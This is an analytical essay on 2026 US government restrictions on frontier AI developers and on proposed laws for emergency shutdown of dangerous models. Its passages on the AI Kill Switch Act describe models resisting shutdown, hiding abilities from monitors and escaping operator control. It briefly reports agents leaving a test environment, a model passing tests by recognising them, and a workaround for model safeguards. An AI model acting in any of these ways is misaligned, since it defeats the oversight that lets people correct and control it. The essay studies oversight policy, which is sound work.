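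American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its contractual restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, and so a danger to national security, or treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

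Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency in a social media post to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The formal designation came on 4 March in two letters, each based on a different procurement law, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

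These restrictions applied to the organisation, but the government imposed them as a customer, not a regulator. Anthropic could still train and release any model it chose. The letters barred its products from Pentagon systems, whether sold directly or through another contractor. Hegseth's announcement went much further. Taken literally, it would have stopped a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude for its payroll. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

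Anthropic challenged each letter in a different court, and the courts disagreed. In California, the government's entire justification was a four-page memo by a Pentagon under secretary, whose main fear was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed, and the government did not dispute, that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model first. Government lawyers then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model with opaque workings. They argued instead that Anthropic could not be trusted, citing its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 27 August the judge ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its opinions, and that it should have let Anthropic answer the accusation first. The lawyers also conceded that no statute allowed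 Hegseth's wider ban on contractors.

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential. On 8 April, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), it refused to suspend the designation under the other law. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation, two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a national-security risk. Judge Gregory Katsas thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered authorised, Huamani reported.

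Both courts accept that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but they differ on whether distrust is enough to designate a developer a risk. At the hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor could justify the decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Nobody can fully inspect any frontier model, so by that reasoning an official could designate almost any developer they distrusted.

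On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, objecting on similar grounds. It argued that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. The full court had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

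### A voluntary order

Anthropic had meanwhile chosen to restrict the release of one of its own models. On 7 April it announced Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to strengthen their defences. Federal agencies that were supposed to be phasing out Anthropic's products soon wanted access, and the California judge later cited their interest as a reason to doubt that the government really considered the company a saboteur.

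Mythos also started a debate inside the White House. According to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett floated licensing AI models much as the government approves medicines. Technology companies and other officials objected. Trump was due to sign a milder order on 21 May that offered agencies 90 days' early access to powerful models, but he withdrew it at the last minute. On 2 June he signed a version that cut the period to 30 days.

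Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a voluntary scheme for models with advanced cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and work with officials to choose those partners. The scheme does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and the order creates no right enforceable against the government in court.

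The trigger is a dangerous capability, but the tests are secret, so outsiders cannot check whether officials apply them evenly. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that the government could widen the scheme without public notice, and asked whether officials might use the review period to extract concessions. CSIS doubted that the order would change much, because most major developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release.

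### Ninety minutes to comply

On Friday 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Fable was a limited version of Mythos that the company had released widely that week, according to AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not separate foreign users from Americans in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

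Lutnick had formally restricted two models and one class of users, but every customer lost access. The letter also covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff, including those working in the United States, so it interfered with internal deployment, unlike an ordinary release rule.

According to Dawn, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that he acted after an American company warned senior officials that researchers had found a way round the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them. *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed the government should be able to block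 unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process for doing so.

The letter rested on two provisions. One lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence because its exports might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. Officials often send such "is informed" letters to stop particular sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to China. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes the breadth of this one as unprecedented. Mayer Brown knew of no earlier case in which the department had used these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

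It is also doubtful that answering a prompt is an export. Under the department's rules, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. The department itself said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend the department's powers to remote access, which suggests that legislators thought those powers did not yet cover it.

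The department's best reply is that access could gradually transfer the technology to a rival through distillation, in which the rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But the rules on foreigners inside the United States do not cover object code, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. Harvard Law Review therefore doubts that the mere possibility of distillation should count.

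An Anthropic customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Three days later Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. By then Fable had been offline for 18 days.

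### Requests instead of orders

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 for 26 June. Instead it released the model that day to a small group of partners and gave the government their names. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the government had requested it. Officials approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. They had delayed it for 12 days without issuing an order.

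Until July, Anthropic had picked the organisations in Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had run a similar programme called Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that both companies' partner lists now required government approval. CNBC relied on two unnamed sources, and the White House responded that participation was voluntary.

Executive Order 14409 gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. They finished it in early August but did not publish it. CBS News reported that it was still secret on 10 September. It remained secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who had seen it and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Developers outside the small circle that deals with the White House could not look up what the government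 expected of them.

### The case for acting fast

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the June order as a way to promote innovation while protecting critical infrastructure. On this account, officials cooperate with willing companies and step in only when national security requires it. Lutnick's letter then looks like an emergency exception. Fable was already public, and if someone could get past its safeguards, every day of consultation would have given hostile intelligence services another day to search for flaws in American software.

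Mayer Brown thought the concern about foreign intelligence had a factual basis and that an emergency letter did not rule out a more tailored rule later. Even the Center for American Progress, which strongly opposes the administration's approach, conceded that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Congress had not passed a law for stopping a dangerous model, so officials also lacked a better tool.

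The need for speed justifies the shutdown better than it justifies how officials carried it out. It doesn't explain why the letter covered Anthropic's foreign engineers, some of whom might have helped repair the safeguards, or why officials kept their reasons secret once the models were offline. The shutdown also harmed security, since defenders were using such models to find and fix vulnerabilities. Four members of the House, two from each party, made this point to Lutnick on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026).

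They also asked whether his department had followed the interagency and public notice process that export law requires before controlling an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

### Was this licensing in practice?

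In a Center for American Progress article, Conner calls the result "de facto licensing". He accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that officials ended up deciding what standards a model must meet, who could use it early and when the public could have it. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so it could hardly treat a request as optional. Conner warns that a president could secretly let one party's campaign use a new model before an election and refuse the other. That example is hypothetical, but nothing the government has published would rule it out. Conner also wrote the October article, so the two are not independent, though he reports that experts across the political spectrum use the same description.

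OpenAI could legally have released GPT-5.6 without approval, which a true licensing law would have prohibited. But it reluctantly changed its plans and launched broadly only once officials agreed, which for those 12 days had much the same effect as a licence. The evidence that this became a permanent system is weaker, because it rests on unnamed sources and a framework that outsiders haven't read. Still, CSIS had complained in its analysis of the June order that the administration had no appetite for regulation, and Lutnick's letter soon made that judgement out of date. The disclaimer in the order was therefore a poor guide to what officials would do.

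### Five tests

A government that restricts a developer without a new statute should at least identify its legal authority, publish its criteria, treat similar developers alike, give reasons and allow a court to review its decision. The 2026 measures failed to meet these standards in different ways.

| | Pentagon's designation of Anthropic | Export controls on Mythos and Fable | GPT-5.6 request, partner lists and framework |
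|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal authority** | Two procurement laws; the government lost under one and won under the other | Two export provisions that officials had never used this way | No binding order; the executive order disclaims any licensing power |
| **Public criteria** | A definition of supply-chain risk in the statute | None | Classified tests and an unpublished framework |
| **Equal treatment** | One company, though its models were no riskier than others | One company | At least Anthropic and OpenAI |
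| **Reasons given** | A short memo that Anthropic saw only after suing | A confidential letter that leaked within days | No detailed reasons |
| **Appeal to a court** | Yes, in two courts | A customer sued, but the controls ended a week later | Little or nothing to challenge |

Equal treatment is the hardest of these to judge for the export controls, because the Commerce Department did not publish its criteria. CSIS describes an OpenAI model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, as similar in ability to Mythos, but OpenAI received no such letter. The four House members asked Lutnick whether he had tested every developer's models against the same standard. Some observers suspected that the administration was continuing the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, but that would not explain why officials also delayed OpenAI's model two weeks later, or why they lifted the controls so soon. A hurried reaction to one alarming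 report fits those facts at least as well.

The developer, like the public, needs to know the reasons for a restriction, because a company cannot fix a problem that officials have not explained. Lutnick's letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Nearly a week after the letter arrived, the House members were still asking what would persuade the department to restore access and who would make that decision.

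The mildest measure, a request to OpenAI, was also the hardest to challenge because there was no order for a judge to strike down. Anthropic could sue over the designation because Hegseth had signed a formal decision, and a judge could examine the memo behind it. A company that reluctantly complies with requests may therefore have less legal protection than one the government openly punishes.

### Would a statute have done better?

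Some of the difficulties would arise under any release-level restriction, however carefully Congress wrote it. A rule that excludes foreign users will shut out everyone if the developer cannot tell which users are foreign. A shutdown also takes a useful tool from defenders. But the episode showed that a government can stop access to a model within hours when the model runs on its developer's servers, and can restore access almost as quickly. GPT-5.6's release showed that a staged launch need not delay a product for long. Nobody knows whether any of these measures prevented an attack, so the events of 2026 are better evidence about the drawbacks of acting early than about its benefits.

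The secrecy, the uncertain legal basis and the lack of an appeal came mainly from relying on officials' discretion. Congress could authorise an emergency stop and require officials to explain it to the developer within days, and legislators have since drafted bills along these lines. Some secrecy would remain even under a statute, because publishing the NSA's cyber tests might help attackers and would let developers train their models to pass. Someone would also still have to judge how serious a reported weakness was.

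The Pentagon's designation is weak evidence about restricting dangerous AI, because it arose from a contract dispute and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than its rivals. It is better evidence of how broad a power over an organisation can be. Hegseth's announcement threatened Anthropic's business with companies whose use of Claude had nothing to do with national security. Lutnick's letter named two models, and he withdrew it once their safeguards had improved.

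Neither man restricted training, so the events of 2026 provide no evidence of how restricting training would work. Anthropic was free to train a more capable successor throughout the 18 days that Fable was offline.

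## What procedure and what proof should a restriction need?

When the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off foreign users in June, no published rule set out what officials had to prove or how long the order could last. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) quoted Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, as saying "Things feel very ad hoc". Six federal proposals from 2026 would create a more orderly process. Most include a procedure for stopping a dangerous model, but they disagree about who should decide, what evidence to require, how long a restriction should last and what appeals to allow.

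### Where the six proposals stand

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. Under its main provision, private auditors would regularly judge whether developers were doing enough about risk, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would run the scheme, according to the legal research group LawAI. The centre, which already tests models that developers volunteer, would get $100 million a year, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. The draft would also override state laws on developing AI models for three years, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed it, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation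 bill*.

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from that draft (Baeza Garcia 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent checks on AI, welcomed the bill. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* objects that it would override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that it leaves out the earlier draft's protection for whistleblowers. Without that protection, an employee could lose their job for reporting a danger through the bill's own channel.

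Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. It would require developers to be able to shut down their models and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. ARI and another safety group praised it, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Lieu was still urging colleagues to support it in mid-September.

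John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a Senate bill that would create a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models. A company could challenge a block in federal court. The senators had published no text by mid-September, when Stan reported that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Two weeks later the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said his committee could not take up a bill until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is weak. A coalition of advocacy groups asked senators to let the government, not the companies, set binding standards, in a letter published by ARI (2026).

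Anthropic is both a subject of this argument and a participant in it. In June it asked Congress to let the government block or delay deployments that pose catastrophic risks, Quartz (2026) reported. But it later objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to stop models, and that objection held up the Senate agreement, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk. In October Politico obtained a confidential bill that Anthropic had shown to lawmakers, under which the department would have to persuade a judge. Critics called the bill autocratic and said it let technology firms decide how many deaths are acceptable, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026).

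ARI published its own framework, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, in August. It sets out principles, not a bill, and ARI reserves judgement on any legislation until it sees the wording.

None of these is close to becoming law. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The two House bills will lapse unless this Congress passes them before it ends on 3 January 2027. On 19 November, three House members published only an outline for another bipartisan bill, announced in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

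The table compares the five proposals that include a power to stop a model. It omits the Great American AI Act because the FRONTIER Act has largely taken over its provisions on frontier developers.

| | Who decides | What officials must show | How long an order lasts | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** | Commerce secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk, with "adequate evidence" if the developer asks for a hearing | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | A hearing within the department, then a federal court once the order is final |
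| **AI Kill Switch Act** | Homeland security secretary | That a listed kind of incident has occurred | No end date | The same secretary, or a federal appeals court |
| **Senate negotiators' draft** | The government, with the extent of its power unsettled | That the model is unsafe | No published text | Federal court |
| **Anthropic's leaked draft** | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Not reported | A court is involved from the start |
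| **ARI's framework** | Senior officials named in the law, then a judge | Substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm | 72 hours, unless the government asks a court to extend it | The usual appeals |

### How long before a judge sees the order?

Suppose the Commerce Department hears that Larch's new model can help attackers shut down hospitals. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as received by the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the commerce secretary stop the model with a provisional order. He would normally have to warn Larch first and give it a chance to fix the problem. If the danger was too imminent to wait, he could issue the order at once, provided he explained why in writing.

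Larch would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days from the request to decide. His department would have to show Larch the information it relied on and demonstrate that "adequate evidence" supported the order. The bill does not define that phrase, but federal contracting rules use it for suspending a supplier, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. The secretary or someone he had chosen would run the hearing.

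No court could review the order during this time, unless Larch argued that the law itself was unconstitutional. A judge could look at the evidence only after the secretary had made the order final, which might take 45 days. Fable was offline for 18 days, so an order like the one against Anthropic could begin and end before any judge could examine it. A court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. It would review whether the secretary had reasoned properly, and could not overturn the order merely because it disagreed with him about the model.

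Anthropic's draft would require a judge's approval before a model is suspended. An outside evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the Commerce Department, which could then apply to a federal judge. Customers could keep using the model until the judge acted. The judge could act quickly, since federal courts can issue a temporary restraining order within hours. But officials would need evidence they could present in court, and the first sign of danger may be only a credible report from another company.

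Under ARI's framework, an order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government had gone to court. If it had, the order would stay in force while the judge considered it, but would lapse if the court missed a fixed deadline. This seems the best sequence for an emergency because the model is off while the judge reads the evidence, and an official with no evidence can keep it off for only three days.

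The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the version the U.S. House of Representatives received, would let the homeland security secretary act only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind of incident is unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. The other kinds require no harm. They cover a model that interferes with an instruction to shut down, hides its abilities or actions from a monitoring system, or escapes its operator's control. The secretary could therefore act before a catastrophe if the model misbehaved first, but would have no power over a well-behaved model that could teach a novice to make a virus.

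Lieu's bill also excludes incidents in structured testing. The Hugging Face attack, which became public days before Lieu introduced the bill, began during an internal evaluation at OpenAI. OpenAI could have argued that the exclusion applied. Officials could have answered that the bill defines testing as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. A shutdown law should state whether it covers incidents that begin in testing and continue outside the controlled environment.

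A company ordered to shut down a model would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. He would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but the bill does not specify what the court should require of the government. The bill would not apply to Larch, because it covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year, and Larch's revenue was $400 million.

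The FRONTIER Act also leaves a gap, because its emergency orders would apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later stages of training. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below that. The bill would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it, even though developers need less compute each year to reach the same abilities. The new procedure would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model above the threshold because of an imminent catastrophic risk. For models below it, officials would still have only the powers they used in June.

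### How sure should officials be?

A procedure settles who examines the evidence, but not how strong the evidence has to be. Suppose that wrongly blocking a safe model costs $2 billion in lost sales and lost benefits to users, and that releasing a dangerous one leads to a catastrophe costing $500 billion. If p is the probability that a model is dangerous, blocking it is worthwhile on average when

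p × $500 billion > (1 − p) × $2 billion,

which is true whenever p is above 0.4%. Officials who waited until they were even 5% sure would be waiting too long.

They would learn about p mainly from tests. Suppose that ten of 1,000 new models (1%) are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. It would flag eight dangerous models and 99 safe ones, so a flagged model would have about a 7.5% chance (8 in 107) of being dangerous.

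That figure surprises many people because the test sounds accurate. It arises because safe models are so much more common that the small share wrongly flagged outnumbers the dangerous models caught, even though the test catches nearly all of those. Blocking a flagged model is still clearly right on average, because it prevents an expected loss of about $37 billion and costs about $1.9 billion. But in more than nine out of ten cases, the developer will be able to say truthfully that its model was safe.

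Civil courts usually require proof that a claim is more likely than not to be true, a probability above 50%. If officials had to prove to that standard that a model was dangerous, they could never block one based on this test.

| Policy for the 1,000 models | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release all of them | 10 | 0 | $5,000 billion |
| Block only those more likely than not to be dangerous | 10 | 0 | $5,000 billion |
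| Block all of them | 0 | 990 | $1,980 billion |
| Block those the test flags | 2 | 99 | $1,198 billion |

The test is useful because it lets most safe models through. Without it, blocking every model would be better than releasing every model. A model that passes has only a 0.2% chance of being dangerous, which is low enough to justify releasing it.

Officials could try to reach 50% by testing again. If a second test had the same error rates but made its mistakes independently, a model that failed both would have a 39% chance of being dangerous. A model that failed three such tests would have an 84% chance. But nearly half of the dangerous models would pass at least one of the three, so a government that waited for three failures would not restrict them. Two real tests would also probably not be independent, because a dangerous model that recognises when it is being tested may pass both.

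These results depend on made-up inputs. If fewer than about one model in 2,000 is dangerous, blocking those that fail this test is no longer worthwhile. The calculation also assumes that a dangerous model would certainly cause the catastrophe if released. If the chance is lower, blocking a flagged model is still worthwhile until that chance falls to about one in 20. Someone who thinks that catastrophic models are very rare, or that society would usually stop the harm in time, can accept the arithmetic and still oppose the order.

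The size of the harm matters just as much. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If wrongly blocking a model again costs $2 billion, and we count only money, blocking it to prevent $1 billion of damage is worthwhile only if the danger is at least 67% likely. The threshold falls to 17% for $10 billion of damage and 0.4% for $500 billion. A more-likely-than-not standard is therefore slightly too easy to meet for the smallest harms these proposals cover, and far too hard for the largest. A better law would require less certainty when the possible harm is larger.

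Another provision of the FRONTIER Act comes close to this reasoning. Outside assessors must judge whether a developer has reduced risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. A flagged model in the example would easily fail that test. But failure leads first to recommendations, and the assessor refers the case for an emergency order only if the danger is also imminent.

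### Proving a risk and proving harm

The example assumes that officials must prove that the model is dangerous. Requiring them to prove only that it poses a serious risk could change the outcome. Officials who put the chance of a catastrophe at 7.5% cannot show that one will probably happen, but they may well be able to show that the chance is probably above 0.4%.

The FRONTIER Act takes the second route. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to mass harm. An official would have to prove that such a risk exists, but not that anyone is likely to die. However, the bill doesn't specify how large a risk must be to count as material, and a judge unused to thinking about rare disasters might find 7.5% too speculative.

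ARI would require substantial evidence of "present or imminent severe harm". In American law, substantial evidence is a modest standard, met by evidence that a reasonable person could accept as adequate, even if others might disagree. But the evidence must show harm rather than risk, so a court could read the framework more strictly than ARI probably intends, because ARI also wants officials to be able to recall a model that merely "risks causing" severe harm. The framework would be better if it used the word "risk" in both places.

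Requiring harm to be imminent causes a further problem. Suppose Larch plans to publish the weights of a model that can guide a novice through making a virus, which would take the novice a year. Any deaths would not be imminent in the ordinary sense, but the last chance to prevent them is before publication. A model that helps to build its successor raises the same problem, because the successor may be the dangerous one. Anthropic's June proposal listed AI-accelerated AI development as one of four catastrophic risks, but the leaked draft, as reported, covered only biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

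The FRONTIER Act covers a risk that is "present or impending", so the secretary could argue that the risk begins on the day of publication, even if the deaths would come later. Writing this into the law would be safer, for example by counting a danger as imminent if waiting would remove the last good chance to prevent it.

The requirement is still useful because it confines emergency powers to emergencies and leaves slower dangers to ordinary rules, which allow time for consultation and argument. A government that can shut down any model with a 0.4% risk, at any time and on its own judgement, has enormous power over the industry. A low standard of proof is acceptable only if the orders it permits do limited damage when they are wrong.

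### Short orders and second tests

The simplest way to limit the damage from a mistaken order is to make the first order short. If blocking a safe model for a year costs $2 billion, and the loss builds up evenly, a 45-day order costs about $250 million and a 72-hour order about $16 million.

A short order prevents harm for only 45 days, so it is better value only if officials learn enough in that time. If they can establish whether the danger is real, and then keep only the dangerous models off the market, the government prevents the whole $500 billion loss for $250 million. Blocking would then be worthwhile even if the risk of that loss were only 0.05%. If officials learn nothing, they will face the same choice with the same evidence when the order expires.

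An order should therefore require stronger evidence the longer it lasts. The FRONTIER Act partly does this. A preliminary determination is enough for the first 45 days, but a final order needs a written finding, and the department must apply any testing methods it has published. Each renewal requires a new finding on current facts. The secretary also cannot repeat a provisional order unless the facts have materially changed. But the standard of proof does not rise with each renewal, and nothing limits the number of renewals. Four in a row would keep a model off the market for more than a year. Congress could require officials to show stronger evidence after 90 days, or to get a judge's approval.

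The second test should not simply overrule the first. In the example, a model that fails one test and passes another still has a 1.8% chance of being dangerous, more than four times the break-even point. Officials would need either a better test or a change to the model that removed the danger.

A mistaken emergency order under the FRONTIER Act can do more harm than its length suggests because, unless the secretary decides otherwise, it also covers any later model trained in substantial part on the blocked model's outputs. This prevents a developer from copying a dangerous ability into a model with a new name. But developers often use one model to produce training data for the next, so an order against a safe model could also hold up its successors.

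### Who runs the tests?

The example's error rates assume an honest tester. Suppose instead that developers pick a lenient one, who catches only four of the ten dangerous models and flags 2% of the safe ones. A flagged model would now have a 17% chance of being dangerous, so the test would look more reliable to a judge, and developers would face far fewer false alarms. But six dangerous models would reach the public, and the total cost would rise from $1,198 billion to about $3,040 billion. Counting mistaken orders is therefore a poor way to judge a tester, because courts and journalists see false alarms but don't see a missed danger until something goes wrong.

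Anthropic's draft would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. That removes the most direct conflict of interest, but an evaluator would still know that the developer could hire someone else next year. The FRONTIER Act requires the Commerce Department to license assessors and check their independence from the industry. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have to hire one, so no licensed assessor would examine Larch. An auditor would check each year whether Larch was following its own safety plan, but this is less likely than an assessment to reveal a danger the plan overlooked.

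The bill also protects licensed assessors from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct. Supporters can argue that nobody would take on the work if one missed danger could bankrupt them. Fathom expects competition between assessors to improve their methods. ARI disagrees, writing that nothing could be worse for AI safety than a market of assessors with immunity from their own negligence.

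Under ARI's framework, government examiners would do all the testing at first. Private assessors would join later if enough good ones existed. Eventually, for each kind of risk, a developer would choose one assessor and the government would assign a second. Fees would pass through a fund that the regulator controls, and no assessor could depend on one developer for too much of its income. A marked difference between the two assessments would prompt a review, which would help expose a lenient assessor. The weakness is that the government would have to hire and keep people whom the companies also want and can pay much more.

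### Reasons that others can check

The FRONTIER Act would give developers protections that Anthropic did not have in June. Every order would have to describe the danger, set a timetable and state the conditions for lifting it. If a change to the model would remove the danger, the order would also have to describe that change. The secretary would have 14 days to answer a developer who applied to have the order lifted.

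The public would learn less than the developer. The secretary would have to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with sensitive details removed. Provisional orders would not have to be published, though congressional committees would receive a copy within three days. If a provisional order expired after 45 days, the public might never see the reasons for it. The AI Kill Switch Act requires a report to Congress but no public explanation.

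Publication would also show how often officials are wrong. No one knows the true error rates of tests for dangerous capabilities, and a government that kept its orders secret would never learn them. If officials published 20 orders and later tests cleared 19 of the models, researchers could compare that share with the one they had expected. The FRONTIER Act requires regular reports to Congress on the outcome of each order, and these would provide part of this record.

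### Should the government pay for its mistakes?

Neither House bill includes compensation in its emergency powers. The case for compensation is strong in the example, because the public benefits while 99 developers who did nothing wrong bear the cost. Paying each of them $2 billion would cost $198 billion, compared with $4,000 billion of harm prevented. A levy of about $198 million on each of the 1,000 models would cover the payments. If orders ended after 45 days, a levy of about $25 million would be enough.

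Under Nozick's rule, a company that could still sell its older models might receive no compensation. The economic argument for compensation applies more widely, since developers who expect it have less reason to fight a temporary order or to hide a worrying result from the tester.

But nobody can observe what a blocked model would have done, so it is hard to tell which developers the government has wronged. A workable rule would base compensation on why the order ended. The government would compensate the developer for its losses if the secretary or a court lifted the order without requiring any change to the model, but would pay nothing if the developer had to repair the model first. The FRONTIER Act already requires the secretary to state in writing why he is lifting an order, so Congress could tie payment to that decision.

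This rule would tempt officials to demand a trivial repair to avoid paying, so an independent body would have to decide disputed claims. If the money came from the Commerce Department's own budget, officials would bear the cost of every mistaken order but see none of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe, so they would act too rarely. A levy on the industry or a general fund would avoid that problem. Neither source of money would help a hospital that had relied on the blocked model to find flaws in its computers, so officials should also consider exempting some users from an order.

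### An end date for the law itself

Orders should expire, and perhaps the power to make them should too. ARI's framework would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it, and independent reviewers would examine each part before then. The expiry date and reviews would guard against extending temporary limits without much thought, a habit familiar from research on dangerous viruses.

An end date could also let the law lapse just as models became more dangerous, if Congress failed to agree on a renewal. Companies that disliked the law would only have to block a vote. Congress could reduce that risk by making the emergency power lapse separately from the duty to test and report, so that one failed vote would not deprive the government of both authority and information. Because nine years is a long time in AI, ARI wants officials to revise the safety standards on a fixed cycle and to replace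 the compute threshold with a measure of capability once a workable one exists.

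## Which instrument suits which dangerous capability?

Officials do not yet have a measure of capability good enough to replace the compute threshold, so legislators still have to choose between restricting the organisation, the training run and the finished model. The right choice may depend on the danger. Larch starts pretraining in March, its engineers use the model from August, and the public gets it in October. The model's ability to help people make biological weapons matters most once the public has it. Its ability to hack can do damage earlier, during the summer's tests. AI research without human oversight could become dangerous in August, even if Larch never released the model.

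### Biological weapons

Very few people want to make a biological weapon, so a model that could help them becomes much more dangerous when millions can use it. For Larch's model, that increase in danger comes in October, or earlier if someone steals the weights.

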